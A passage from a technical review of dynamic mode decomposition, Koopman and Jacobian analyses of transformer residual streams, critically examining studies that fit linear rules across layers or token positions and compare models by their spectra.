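| Token embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
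| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

Predicting a stream of zeros would give a value of 0, so the operator does slightly worse than that at the first step. The other six models have the same profile, with a flat interior near 0.99 and poor fits at both ends. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the network is close to linear in its interior and concentrates its nonlinearity at the input and output.

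The table doesn't establish the second half of that conclusion, because a shared matrix also fits poorly at a layer that is linear but follows a different rule from the rest. For example, suppose a network has 36 layers and its state is a single number. The first layer multiplies the number by 10 and the other 35 leave it unchanged. Starting from 1, the states are 1, 10, 10 and so on, and the best single multiplier is 1.003. It explains 19 per cent of the variance at the first step and almost all of it afterwards, which looks much like the published profile even though every layer is exactly linear.

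The linear rule fits the early layers poorly in this example partly because their states are small. Least squares minimises absolute errors, so large states dominate the fit. Residual streams in real models also grow with depth, so *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives each layer's states their own distribution. Fitting a separate matrix to the first transition alone would help show whether that layer is nonlinear or just different from the others.

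### Predicting no change

The interior value of 0.99 should be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline assumes that a layer does nothing and predicts that the next stream equals the current one. If a layer's update is a tenth as long as the stream it produces, this prediction has a relative error of 0.1 and explains 0.99 of the variance. The fit could therefore reach 0.99 in the interior without capturing anything about what the layers do.

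Kayal and Dashti report this baseline for five of the 57 subjects. Predicting no change gave a mean error of 0.245, and the fitted operator gave 0.190, about 22 per cent lower. Subtracting the squared errors from 1 gives about 0.94 and 0.96. On this measure, most of the apparent success comes from the streams' similarity to each other and only a little from the operator.

This conversion is rough because squaring an average error underweights the layers with the largest errors. It turns the mean error over all subjects, 0.184, into 0.97, whereas the published average over layers is 0.91. With that caveat, the ratio of the two squared errors is 0.60, so the operator accounts for perhaps 40 per cent of the squared size of the updates. That is a real effect if it holds up, but it is much weaker than near-perfect linearity.

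Two further gaps make the effect hard to judge. The baseline isn't broken down by layer, so the improvement could come mostly from the interior or mostly from a few layers at the ends. Kayal and Dashti also fit each operator to all of a subject's transitions and don't describe a held-out set for the errors. The quoted errors therefore appear to measure how well each operator fits its own training data, and some of the 22 per cent may disappear on new questions.

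Holding out layers would test the claim of a shared rule more directly than holding out questions, which would test for overfitting. An experimenter could fit the operator to alternate transitions in the interior and use it to predict the rest. If the layers follow one rule, those predictions should beat the no-change baseline.

Predicting several layers ahead would be another useful test. Kayal and Dashti start every prediction from the true stream at the previous layer, so errors can't accumulate. If applying the operator ten times doesn't predict the stream ten layers later, its eigenvalues are not growth and decay rates of the network, even if the one-step error is very small.

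Kayal and Dashti also argue for linearity by comparing their operator with kernel DMD, which computes many nonlinear functions of the states and fits a linear rule to those. The kernel versions had errors ranging from 0.64 to 11.83, all worse than the error from predicting no change. A nonlinear method that does worse than this baseline has probably failed for technical reasons, such as an unsuitable kernel, and its failure is not evidence that the layers are linear.

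### What the fingerprints capture

Even a rough operator might yield useful fingerprints. MMLU sorts its subjects into four categories: science and technology, humanities, social sciences, and other. In Qwen2.5-3B, the subject with the nearest fingerprint was in the same category 72 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent by chance. Kayal and Dashti also compared the fingerprints with the meanings of the subjects' names, as measured by a separate language model. For 75 per cent of subjects, at least one of the three subjects with the nearest fingerprints was also among the three with the closest names in meaning, compared with 16 per cent by chance.

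To check that the fingerprints are stable, they randomly split each subject's questions into two halves of 50 and computed a fingerprint from each half. When they compared a first-half fingerprint with all 57 from the second half, the nearest match came from the same subject 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent by chance. Across all seven models, this figure ranged from 93 to 100 per cent, and the share of neighbours in the same category ranged from 63 to 74 per cent.

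The most suggestive result is that subjects with similar fingerprints did not always have similar meanings. College computer science, econometrics and computer security all had machine learning among their three nearest fingerprints. Kayal and Dashti say one possible reading is that the model applies a shared quantitative computation to all of them. But questions in these subjects may also share vocabulary and notation, which would make their streams similar whatever the layers did.

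The same doubt applies to all the fingerprint results. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with static descriptions of a topic, such as the average of its streams or the directions in which the streams vary most, and that such descriptions might recover the same categories. High agreement between two halves of a subject's questions doesn't remove the doubt, because an average stream could be just as reproducible.

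The paper's own results suggest that the categories may owe little to the dynamics, although only the missing baseline could settle this. The paper repeats the category test with different numbers of modes, and with all 100 the share of neighbours in the same category was again 72 per cent. The ranking of modes doesn't matter in that case, because the fingerprint includes every one. According to the paper's formulas, the fingerprint is then the span of the 100 strongest patterns in the recorded states, each moved forward by one layer. If small updates hardly move these patterns, the span should be close to what a principal component analysis would find without using the order of the layers.

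The fingerprint also discards the eigenvalues. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the modes of the spiral A₁ and of the straight contraction A₃ both span the whole plane, so the fingerprint distance between them is 0, while their DSA distance is 0.66. Comparing mode subspaces can show that a model moves two topics along similar directions, but not that it moves them in the same way.

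All these comparisons are between topics within one model. Kayal and Dashti state that they did not test whether two models give the same topic similar subspaces. For most pairs of models, the angles could not be measured directly because the streams have different widths (2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). One could instead compare the models' tables of distances between the 57 subjects, much as CKA does. Kayal and Dashti do report that models with better MMLU scores tend to have fingerprints that match the categories more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.79. They treat this as a hypothesis because it is based on seven models and depends heavily on the weakest.

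They also did not intervene on the modes to see whether the model's answers changed, so a mode could describe the streams accurately without affecting the answer.

### Replacing layers with the fitted rule

A more demanding test is to replace some layers with the fitted rule and see whether the network still works. A fit that captures 99 per cent of the stream can fail this test if the missing 1 per cent determines the answer.

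Aswani and Jabari (2026) take this approach in *Dynamic mode decomposition along depth in vision transformers*. Vision transformers split an image into small patches and treat them as tokens. According to Kayal and Dashti, the paper applies DMD along depth to test whether a low-rank linear operator can approximate a run of nonlinear blocks, so that engineers can prune the blocks and compress the model. Earlier, in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (2024), Aswani, Jabari and Shafique replaced layers of small feedforward networks with DMD predictions. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the best replacement reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.2 per cent for the original network.

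Razzhigaev and colleagues found that removing the most linear layers from language models did less damage when they replaced each one with a linear approximation trained to imitate it. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues replace pruned blocks with a single linear transformation, without further training. These replacements show that a matrix can do most of what some layers do, but not that the same matrix would work elsewhere in the network.

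Reusing a rule at several depths would test that. *Discovering Implicit Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, by Jacobs, Hakim and colleagues, proposes that a few blocks, each applied repeatedly, can replace all the layers in a large vision transformer. For a version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, two such blocks recovered 96 per cent of the original performance, measured by training a simple classifier on the output. This supports the idea that a rule can repeat across layers, but not that the rule can be a matrix, because the blocks are nonlinear.

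The longer paper, *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025), also fits a single matrix along depth, with separate fits for the average patch and for the special tokens that summarise the image or serve as scratch space. It first scales every state to length 1. This keeps the large states of late layers from dominating the fit but removes the stream's growth, so the eigenvalues can describe only changes in direction.

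Two repeated blocks still amount to two rules, rather than one for the whole network. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) similarly divides vision transformers into groups of adjacent layers that behave alike and approximates each group with a simpler model. If language models have the same structure, an operator fitted to all 36 layers blends several rules, and a separate operator for each group would describe the layers better. Kayal and Dashti propose this as the next step for their method.

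## Layers as time, with a separate rule per layer and attention as an input

A single matrix for a whole transformer does not account for each layer having its own weights, or for each token's path through the layers depending on other tokens. Researchers have handled the differing weights by fitting a separate local rule for each layer. To include the influence of other tokens, they have recorded what attention adds at each layer and used it as an input to the fit.

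### The Jacobian of a layer

The Jacobian is the matrix that best approximates a function near one particular state. If F_l is the rule of layer l, h is a stream entering it and δ is a very small change to that stream, then

F_l(h + δ) ≈ F_l(h) + J_l δ

Each entry of J_l gives the rate at which one output coordinate changes with one input coordinate. These rates depend on the state as well as the layer. In the one-unit network from the first section, with no input, the Jacobian is a single number, 2(1 − tanh²(2h)). At h = 0 it is 2, so a small change in h doubles. At the resting point 0.957 it is 0.168, so a small change shrinks to about a sixth.

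Jacobians can differ sharply from the regression matrices of the previous section. Suppose a layer turns the number h into h + sin(10h)/10, and the recorded states range from −10 to 10. The layer never moves a state by more than 0.1, so multiplying by 1 predicts its output almost perfectly. But its derivative is 1 + cos(10h), which varies between 0 and 2, so the layer removes some small changes and doubles others. A layer can therefore have a linear fit of 0.99 and still respond very nonlinearly to small changes.

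A transformer layer adds its output to the stream, so its Jacobian is J = I + R. The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, which carries the old stream forward, and R is the Jacobian of what the layer adds.

With several tokens, every pair has a block of derivatives. The block for tokens s and t describes how a small change to the stream of s affects what the layer adds to the stream of t, and it is zero if s comes after t. That leaves 500,500 pairs in a text of 1,000 tokens. In a model with 4,096 numbers per stream, each block has nearly 17 million entries, so researchers compute only a selection.

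Because of this triangular layout, the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian don't measure how earlier tokens influence later ones, however many tokens there are. For two tokens with one number each, the Jacobian has rows (a, 0) and (b, c), where b is the influence of the earlier token on the later one. Its eigenvalues are a and c, whatever the value of b. Two models could therefore have the same Jacobian spectra but pass different information between tokens.

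### Whether the layers act along the same directions

*Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compares these blocks across layers and tokens in more than 30 language models. The researchers left out the skip connection and decomposed each block as R = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are the matching output directions. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, which give the strength of the connection between each input direction and its output direction.

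To compare layer l with layer l′, they take the K strongest directions of layer l′ and compute

A = U_{l′}ᵀ R_l V_{l′}

If the two layers share their main input and output directions, A is a diagonal matrix of the K largest singular values of R_l. The coupling score is 1 minus the size of A's deviation from this diagonal matrix, with the deviation usually divided by the sum of those singular values.

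A was close to diagonal for many pairs of layers in trained models, but not in untrained ones. Aubry and colleagues also found coupling between different tokens, though it was clearest in the effect of each token's stream on itself. In two Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling across layers rose throughout training and became stronger between neighbouring layers than between distant ones. These results give some support to the idea that layers partly share a rule, and fit the evidence that adjacent layers form groups that behave alike.

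They then averaged the coupling across layers for prompts from six benchmarks and compared it with each model's scores. Coupling accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.8), more than parameter count, depth or stream width did. In three small vision transformers, coupling and test accuracy also rose together over training, with an R² of 0.93.

The correlation doesn't show that coupling makes models better. Longer or better training could increase both coupling and performance, and in the vision experiment the data points were successive checkpoints, so nearly anything that grows with training would correlate with accuracy. The language models also came from a limited number of organisations, so many are closely related and aren't independent evidence.

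Besides alignment, the score also depends on K and on how even the singular values are. If the singular values are all equal and the two layers' directions are unrelated, A is close to zero and the score is about 1 − 1/√K, which approaches 1 as K grows. The benchmark comparison set K to a tenth of the stream's width, so unrelated layers would score about 0.90 in a model of width 1,024 and 0.95 in one of width 4,096. Uneven singular values lower these figures, so a model's score could also rise because its singular values became more even. Subtracting the score of randomly rotated layers would separate these effects from real alignment.

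Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling could explain why streams grow exponentially with depth in most of the models. If every layer had the same Jacobian R = USUᵀ, the stream's component along each column of U would grow by a factor of 1 + s per layer, where s is that column's singular value. Besides coupling between layers, this explanation requires each layer's output directions to match its own input directions, but evidence from a widely studied open model suggests that they mostly don't.

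### From early layers to late ones

That evidence comes from Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, a sequel to their study of smooth paths in Llama. They computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, this time including the skip connection. The starting states were the last-token streams of 1,000 WikiText passages. For most of the analysis, they averaged each layer's 1,000 Jacobians.

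About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues were complex. These come in pairs, each describing a rotation combined with growth or decay. Fernando and Guitchounts take this as a sign that trained transformers route information through rotations. However, the percentage alone is not evidence of any effect of training, because a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which makes nearly 99 per cent of its eigenvalues complex.

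Their measure of change with depth is more informative. Self-alignment is the overlap between the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly and the 64 output directions that it produces most strongly. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and about 0.016 by chance in a model of width 4,096. These are the averages for early, middle and late layers:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
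|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a change from rotation-dominated early layers to near-symmetric late ones. However, high self-alignment doesn't rule out rotation. A symmetric matrix, which only stretches or shrinks along perpendicular directions, scores 1, but a rotation can too. If we put the spiral A₁ from the first section into a larger space where all other directions shrink faster, and measure self-alignment with two directions, the plane with the strongest inputs is also the plane with the strongest outputs. The score is therefore 1, even though every state in that plane turns by 30 degrees.

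Most of the late symmetry comes from the skip connection. With the identity removed from Llama's Jacobians, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. This is the result that conflicts with the explanation of exponential growth. The size of R relative to J also fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. The late layers look symmetric because they respond less to a small change in their input, while the skip connection passes that change on unaltered. The untrained model looks even more symmetric, presumably for the same reason.

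Normalisation may explain part of the decline. If the stream has doubled in length, a nudge of fixed size changes the normalised stream only half as much. Since streams grow with depth, later layers would respond less to the same nudge even if their weights were the same.

A larger limitation is that the Jacobians are exact derivatives of a function that the model seldom applies after the start of a text. Fernando and Guitchounts passed the last token's stream through a copy of the layer with no other tokens present. Attention weights add up to 1, so the token's weight on itself was 1 regardless of its query and key. If that weight was 0.05 in the real passage, the calculation makes the attention path from the token to itself 20 times too strong. It also omits the effect of changing where the token attends.

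With that reservation, the paper's analysis of successive layers shows that the spectrum of one layer can differ greatly from that of all the layers combined. Multiplying the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama gives the effect of a small early change on the final stream. The effective rank of this product, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the effect, was 6.7, compared with 436 for the last layer alone. In OLMo, training reduced the effective rank of the whole product from about 326 to 42. The calculation kept at most 512 directions, so the figure for the untrained model may be too low.

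To find the cause, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition, which writes each Jacobian as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Here Q is a complex version of a rotation, Q* undoes it, Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N has entries only above the diagonal. Setting N to zero preserves every eigenvalue. In Llama, this change raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4, and the other two trained models showed similar sixfold increases. Two models could therefore have identical eigenvalues at every layer but differ greatly in how many directions of a nudge reach the output. Comparing spectra would miss a difference in N at a single layer, but the orthogonal comparison in DSA would detect it.

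### Entering attention as an input

A Jacobian applies to a single state, so comparing models through Jacobians requires many of them. One can instead fit one linear rule per layer to recorded states, as Kim and colleagues do, and add attention as an input. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen follow this approach and try to prove that the result is a property of the model. The state x(l) is one token's stream, and the input u(l) is what the attention half of the layer adds to it:

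x(l+1) = F(x(l), u(l)) = x(l) + u(l) + m(x(l) + u(l))

The function m is the feedforward half, including its normalisation. Since u(l) is recorded, the fit has to approximate only the effect of m.

They first convert each stream into a list of N observables, Ψ(x). In the main version, some observables are the stream's strongest principal components and others are random Fourier features, which are waves along randomly chosen directions. Least squares then finds the matrices A and B that best satisfy

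Ψ(x(l+1)) ≈ AΨ(x(l)) + Bu(l)

A describes what the layer does with the token's own state, and B describes how the layer responds to attention. The main tests use 32 observables and keep only the 64 strongest directions of the attention output, because using the full input would need far more data. What attention adds in the remaining directions is still an input to the layer, but the tests don't record it.

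How the effect is divided between A and B depends on how one treats the link between state and attention. Suppose x(l+1) = 0.5x(l) + u(l), where the attention input u(l) is 0.4x(l) plus unrelated noise. A fit with the input gives A = 0.5, the effect of changing x while holding attention fixed. A fit without the input gives A = 0.9, which also includes the effect of the change in attention that x causes.

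In a real transformer, attention depends on the token's own stream, which supplies the query and one of the values. Dhor and Chen measured this dependence in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. The observables explained only 8, 22 and 16 per cent of the attention output, but the most predictable combination of attention directions had correlations of 0.82, 0.96 and 0.95 with some combination of observables. So a few parts of the input that is treated as external are almost functions of the state.

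Dhor and Chen repeated the fit after removing from u(l) everything that the observables could predict. In least squares, this gives the same A as leaving attention out, just as 0.9 replaced 0.5 in the example. They compared the change in the eigenvalues with the split-half distance, the distance between the spectra from two separate halves of the data, which shows how much sampling error to expect. The eigenvalues moved by 6.8, 9.1 and 5.2 times this distance in the three models. Dhor and Chen report both versions and leave the choice open. When comparing two models, it is important to make the same choice for both and to state which effect A includes.

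### What the recovery theorem requires

Their main theorem concerns the number of samples, M, needed to estimate the eigenvalues of A. After pairing the estimated eigenvalues with the true ones in the best way, the largest error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

√((N + log(1/δ)) / M)

The error therefore shrinks at the rate M^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. They also prove that no other method can improve on this dependence on M. The theorem has several conditions:

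- The observables must be closed under the layer, meaning that the value of each one after the layer is a linear combination of the observables before it, for any fixed attention input. In the squaring example from the first section, log x alone is closed, but x alone is not.
- The inputs must vary in every direction that the fit uses.
- State and input must be uncorrelated.
- The samples must be independent, and extreme values must be rare. (A variant of the estimator tolerates more of them.)
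- A must have a full set of eigenvectors that are not too close to parallel.
- Recovering the eigenvectors, and not just the eigenvalues, also requires the eigenvalues to be well separated.

The correlations of up to 0.96 violate the condition on state and input. Closure also fails. At the middle layer of each model, the fit missed the next layer's observables by 30 per cent of their overall size in GPT-2 small, 18 per cent in Gemma and 15 per cent in Qwen. This error comes from the choice of observables, so more data cannot remove it.

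Without closure, the estimates can still converge, but to the eigenvalues of the best linear fit for the chosen observables. Ordinary least squares converges at the same M^(−1/2) rate in a wide range of problems, including ones with no dynamics, such as fitting a relation between people's heights and weights. Convergence shows that the data determine the fit, but it doesn't show that the fit describes how the network computes. Even with closure, the spectrum in the theorem is a property of the layer and the observables together. Dhor and Chen state this in their formal result, although they call the spectrum a property of the model in the abstract.

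Dhor and Chen's experiments with sparse autoencoders show how much the choice of observables matters. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a stream as a combination of a few active features from a large learned collection. With the 32 most frequently active features as observables, the error in predicting the next layer's values was two to three times that of the main version. When Dhor and Chen picked the features whose activity varied most, the autoencoders did better than the main version. Before the experiment, they had specified that their predicted ordering should hold in at least 80 per cent of cases, but it held in 49 per cent of the 75 cases.

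Dhor and Chen treat layers soundly in their tests but less consistently in their theory. Their equation for F has no layer subscript, and one definition of the data combines transitions from all layers. But they state that they fit A separately at each layer, and their theorem applies at a fixed layer. On held-out transitions, fitting each layer separately instead of using one fit for all layers reduced the error from 0.433 to 0.263 in GPT-2 small, from 0.417 to 0.326 in Gemma and from 0.291 to 0.244 in Qwen. This is direct evidence against one rule for the whole network, which Kayal and Dashti's study does not provide. Neither study includes a comparison with predicting no change.

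Dhor and Chen are inconsistent when they follow a nudge across several layers. They multiply it by powers of a single matrix A, which assumes that every later layer has the same rule. Because they fit each layer separately, they should instead multiply it by the product of the different layers' matrices. They acknowledge that they have not tested their formula against real interventions.

### How fast the spectrum settles in three models

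Nobody knows the true spectrum of a trained transformer, so Dhor and Chen measured how the split-half distance shrank as they added text from WikiText-103. They kept each source sequence entirely in one half, because similar passages on both sides would make the halves agree too well. At the middle layer, with 32 observables, the distance shrank as these powers of M:

| Model | Fitted exponent | Data needed to halve the distance |
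|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 ± 0.007 | 11 times as much |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 ± 0.024 | 8 times as much |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 ± 0.031 | 4 times as much |

Only Qwen reached the predicted exponent of −0.5, and only for the largest eigenvalue error. Its exponent for the median error was −0.338, so the spectrum as a whole did not converge at the predicted rate. The theorem concerns the largest error, but the slower convergence of the median error makes Qwen's result less impressive than it first appears.

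Dhor and Chen ruled out extreme values and correlation within documents as explanations for the slow convergence. Convergence was faster with fewer observables. In GPT-2 small, the exponent was −0.504 with eight observables and −0.239 with 128. The most likely explanation is therefore that they had too little data for the number of observables. They estimate that, for GPT-2 small, the eigenvalue guarantee needs about 10 million samples and the eigenvector guarantee about 6 × 10¹⁶, but they had 400,000. These thresholds include an unknown constant and did not reliably predict which fits reached the expected exponent, but the gap between them suggests that individual eigenvectors are far harder to recover than eigenvalues.

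They offer one further check that the fit captures real dynamics. After they added the logarithm of the stream's length to the observables, the largest growing eigenvalues were 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291, similar to the streams' measured growth per layer of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. But this match is hard to interpret. If a stream grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, its length has an eigenvalue of 1.1, but the logarithm of its length increases by a fixed amount, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. The growing eigenvalue must therefore come partly from the other observables.

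### Why the modes are hard to interpret

Dhor and Chen tested whether the eigenvectors of A, or modes, are natural parts into which to divide a model's computation. They used indirect-object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible for performing this task. Dhor and Chen measured success by how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one, averaged over 4,096 prompts.

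At layer 9, they removed the directions that seemed most important for the answer and measured the drop in this difference:

| Directions removed | Principal components | Koopman modes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 32 | 67 per cent | 41 per cent |

Removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7 per cent. The modes therefore contain information relevant to the task, but principal components, which come from a static analysis, contain more of it in fewer directions. The modes also did not isolate the known attention heads. With 96 of the 128 modes, the overlap with the heads that copy the right name was only 0.260, compared with 0.125 by chance.

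The choice of modes was also unstable. When Dhor and Chen repeated the fit on independent samples of text and picked the 16 most important modes each time, the resulting subspaces had a median agreement of only 0.290, where 1 means identical. If two samples of text give different modes for the same model, matching individual modes between two models is unlikely to work, even where the eigenvalues are stable.

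A result they call the dissociation theorem explains why modes and principal components must differ when A isn't normal. Principal components are always perpendicular to each other, but the eigenvectors of A are perpendicular only if A is normal. A condition number measures how far the eigenvectors are from perpendicular, with 1 meaning exactly perpendicular. It was 79 for GPT-2 small, 38 for Gemma and 495 for Qwen.

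Unlike the eigenvalues, the condition number depends on the coordinates. In the first section, A₁ and M described the same spiral in different coordinates, but the condition number is 1 for A₁ and about 3.8 for M. The theorem also doesn't establish which set of directions is more useful, and it applies to the observables, whereas the experiment used principal components of the raw stream. Dhor and Chen accept these last two limits and present the theorem as a mechanism for the experimental result, not as a proof of it.

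Modes might still be useful for tracking what passes from one layer to another. Dhor and Chen tested this by using a few directions of the stream at one layer to predict the whole stream at a later layer. On a scale where 0 is the best possible choice of directions and 1 is a random choice, principal components did better than modes by 0.48 when predicting one layer ahead. The gap shrank to 0.12 at nine layers, but modes never came out ahead.

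### Two seeds of one architecture

Dhor and Chen propose treating two models as distinct if their spectra are further apart than the split-half distance. They claim that models with equal spectra would respond identically to small interventions, but models with the same eigenvalues can differ in B and so respond differently to attention. Huang and colleagues' InputDSA compares both matrices for this reason.

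They applied the test to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B-Base and three copies of Pythia-160M. The copies had the same architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order, but started from different random weights. For every pair of models, they compared layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, with 32 observables and about 100,000 samples each.

The test classified all 36 comparisons between model families as distinct, but it also classified all nine comparisons between Pythia copies as distinct. Even the closest copies were 4.64 times the split-half distance apart. Without the copies, the test would have looked completely successful.

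Dhor and Chen attribute the failure to the observables. Each model has its own principal components, so the two fits compress their networks in different ways. The split-half distance doesn't include this mismatch because both halves use the same observables. More data makes the problem worse, and with enough data the test would separate almost any two models. Suppose the mismatch adds a constant 0.05 to the distance between two models and the split-half distance is 0.02, for a ratio of 2.5. With four times the data, the split-half distance would ideally fall to 0.01 and the ratio would rise to 5, although neither model had changed.

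Two copies might also fail the test because they do much the same thing a layer apart. In the three larger families, neighbouring layers of the same model typically differed by 3 to 12 times the split-half distance. At the middle layer, the Pythia copies typically differed by 14 times the split-half distance on the largest eigenvalue error and by 4 times on a Wasserstein measure. These ranges are similar, so an offset of one layer could be enough to fail the test. Comparing each layer of one copy with several layers of the other would show whether this happens.

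It is also possible that the copies do have different layer dynamics. Models trained from different random weights may divide the work between layers differently, even if they behave alike. The test would then be correct about the spectra but too strict to show whether two models compute in broadly the same way.

The spectra may still rank models by similarity when a yes-or-no test fails. On the Wasserstein measure, a randomly chosen pair of copies was closer than a randomly chosen pair from different families 84 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent at the middle layer. The middle-layer figure comes from only three pairs of copies and 12 pairs from different families, many of which share a model.

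Dhor and Chen conclude that the threshold should come from retrained copies of the models being compared. A distance between two language models would count as meaningful only if it exceeded the usual distance between copies of each. Retraining large models takes a lot of compute, and their developers rarely release versions trained from different seeds. A partial check that needs less compute is to fit one model twice with different random Fourier features, which would show how much of the distance comes from the choice of observables alone.

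## Token positions as time, comparing models as they read

Comparing two models layer by layer is awkward when one has 12 layers and the other has 48. If token position is the time axis instead, both models take the same number of steps through a text, provided they split it into the same tokens. Each model also applies the same weights at every position.

To record a trajectory, the experimenter chooses a layer, feeds the model a text and saves the residual stream after that layer at every position. A text of 500 tokens gives 500 states and 499 transitions. The experimenter repeats this with more texts and with the other model, then compares the two sets of trajectories using DSA or a similar method. Researchers have used such trajectories to study a single model much more often than to compare models. For example, Goodfire's *Stories in Space* follows a model's activations as it reads short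 stories, to see how it tracks emotions.

### DMD from sentence to sentence

*Representations Matter* (Akrout, 2023) was an early attempt to apply DMD along a text, although Kayal and Dashti cite a 2019 method that used a version of DMD on sequences of words. Akrout used 238 Wikipedia biographies and GPT-3's biographies of the same people to study when language models invent facts. A separate, much smaller model turned each sentence into 384 numbers, and DMD found the matrix that best predicted each sentence's numbers from the previous sentence's numbers.

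All the eigenvalues lay inside the unit circle, so every mode faded from sentence to sentence. In the cases where GPT-3 made major errors, the real biographies had many more slowly fading modes than the generated ones. Akrout suggests that GPT-3 hallucinates when the few modes in its own text have to approximate the many in the real text.

However, the states came from the smaller model, so they describe the texts and not GPT-3's computation. The number of modes also depends on paragraph length. A paragraph of eight sentences has seven transitions, so its fitted matrix can have at most seven nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the paragraph is about. Akrout does not report adjusting for length.

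### How KoopSTD compares spectra

In *KoopSTD*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied a Koopman method to the hidden states of language models. They designed the method for systems in which fast and slow processes overlap. A model reading a text is plausibly such a system, since some of its activity may change at every comma and some only when the topic changes.

KoopSTD first applies a short-time Fourier transform, which slides a window along the trajectory and measures how strongly each coordinate oscillates at each frequency within the window. The results for successive windows become the new states.

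The transform is closely related to delay embedding. Let v be the stacked states in one window, and suppose the next stack is Mv. If the transform keeps every frequency and its phase, it multiplies v by an invertible matrix W. The rule for the transformed states is then WMW⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as M. The transform therefore adds no information about the dynamics, and any benefit comes from letting later analysis weight some frequencies more heavily or discard them. The window also needs to move the same number of tokens per step in both models, because an eigenvalue of 0.9 per token becomes 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, per step when the window moves four tokens at a time.

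The method then reduces the transformed states to their strongest directions and fits a matrix by least squares, as DMD does. Some of the matrix's eigenvalues may be spurious, meaning that they arise from squeezing an infinite-dimensional operator into a finite matrix. Zhang and colleagues remove these by checking each mode's residual. If g is the observable that belongs to the eigenvalue λ, the usual residual is

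residual² = Σ|g(x(t+1)) − λg(x(t))|² / Σ|g(x(t))|²

For an exact mode, each step multiplies g by λ and the residual is 0. The method discards modes whose residual is too large.

On text, this filter can remove correct eigenvalues because new tokens are partly unpredictable. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t+1), where u comes from the new token and is unrelated to anything earlier. The eigenvalue 0.9 is correct, but its residual is √0.19, or about 0.44, so a strict threshold would remove it. The filter can also keep eigenvalues it should remove, because all the residuals are 0 if the fit has enough directions to reproduce the data exactly. Computing the residuals on text not used in the fit would reveal this second problem.

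The last step measures how far the remaining eigenvalues of one system are from those of the other. A Wasserstein distance suits this step because the filter can leave the two systems with different numbers of eigenvalues. Rotating the states, reordering their coordinates or scaling them all by the same number does not change the result, because none of these operations changes the eigenvalues.

Zhang and colleagues tested KoopSTD on the Lorenz system (a standard example of chaos) at different parameter settings, on noisy two-dimensional models of decision-making, and on recurrent networks trained on a memory task. They report that it grouped recordings by their underlying dynamics better than existing measures did. In all three kinds of system, however, each state helps produce the next.

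### Whether larger models are more coherent

Zhang and colleagues gave instructions to GPT-2 models of different sizes and analysed the hidden states of the last layer. They conclude that larger models have more coherent dynamics, while smaller ones are more divergent and unstable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call this a dynamical scaling law in their slides for *ReLaX* (2025), a later method that applies Koopman eigenvalues to text generation. The slides show results that are scattered for small models and clustered for large ones.

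"Coherent" here means that one model's dynamics are similar across different inputs, not that two large models have similar dynamics. The abstract and slides give no effect size for the trend, so readers can't tell from them whether it is larger than the error in the fits.

Several things other than size could produce the trend. Larger GPT-2 models are both deeper and wider. The small version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per stream, according to *Transformers resist their own architecture*. The medium version, which Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) study in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per stream. A comparison within the family can't separate the effects of depth and width, or show whether training contributes anything. Testing untrained models of the same sizes would help show whether training matters.

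A difference in scale could also produce it. Suppose that a state is a single number, x(t) = c + e(t), where c is the same at every position and e(t) is independent noise with variance 1. The system has no memory, because the noise at one position doesn't affect the next. If the experimenter fits a multiplier without first subtracting the mean, the expected result for a long recording is

c² / (c² + 1)

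This is 0 if c = 0 and 0.99 if c = 10. With 100 positions, the estimates also typically vary from text to text by about 0.1 if c = 0, but by only about 0.002 if c = 10. The system with the larger constant would therefore look more persistent and more coherent, although neither system has any dynamics. Larger models could show the same effect if their streams have a larger common component relative to their variation. Subtracting each trajectory's mean removes the effect, but multiplying all the states by one number doesn't.

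Estimation noise is another possible cause. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that one of the two main problems in applying Koopman methods to language models is distinguishing true modes from numerical artefacts. If this noise is worse in small models, their spectra will scatter across prompts even if their underlying dynamics are as consistent as those of larger models. The split-half distance for a long text would show how much scatter to expect.

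### No position produces the next

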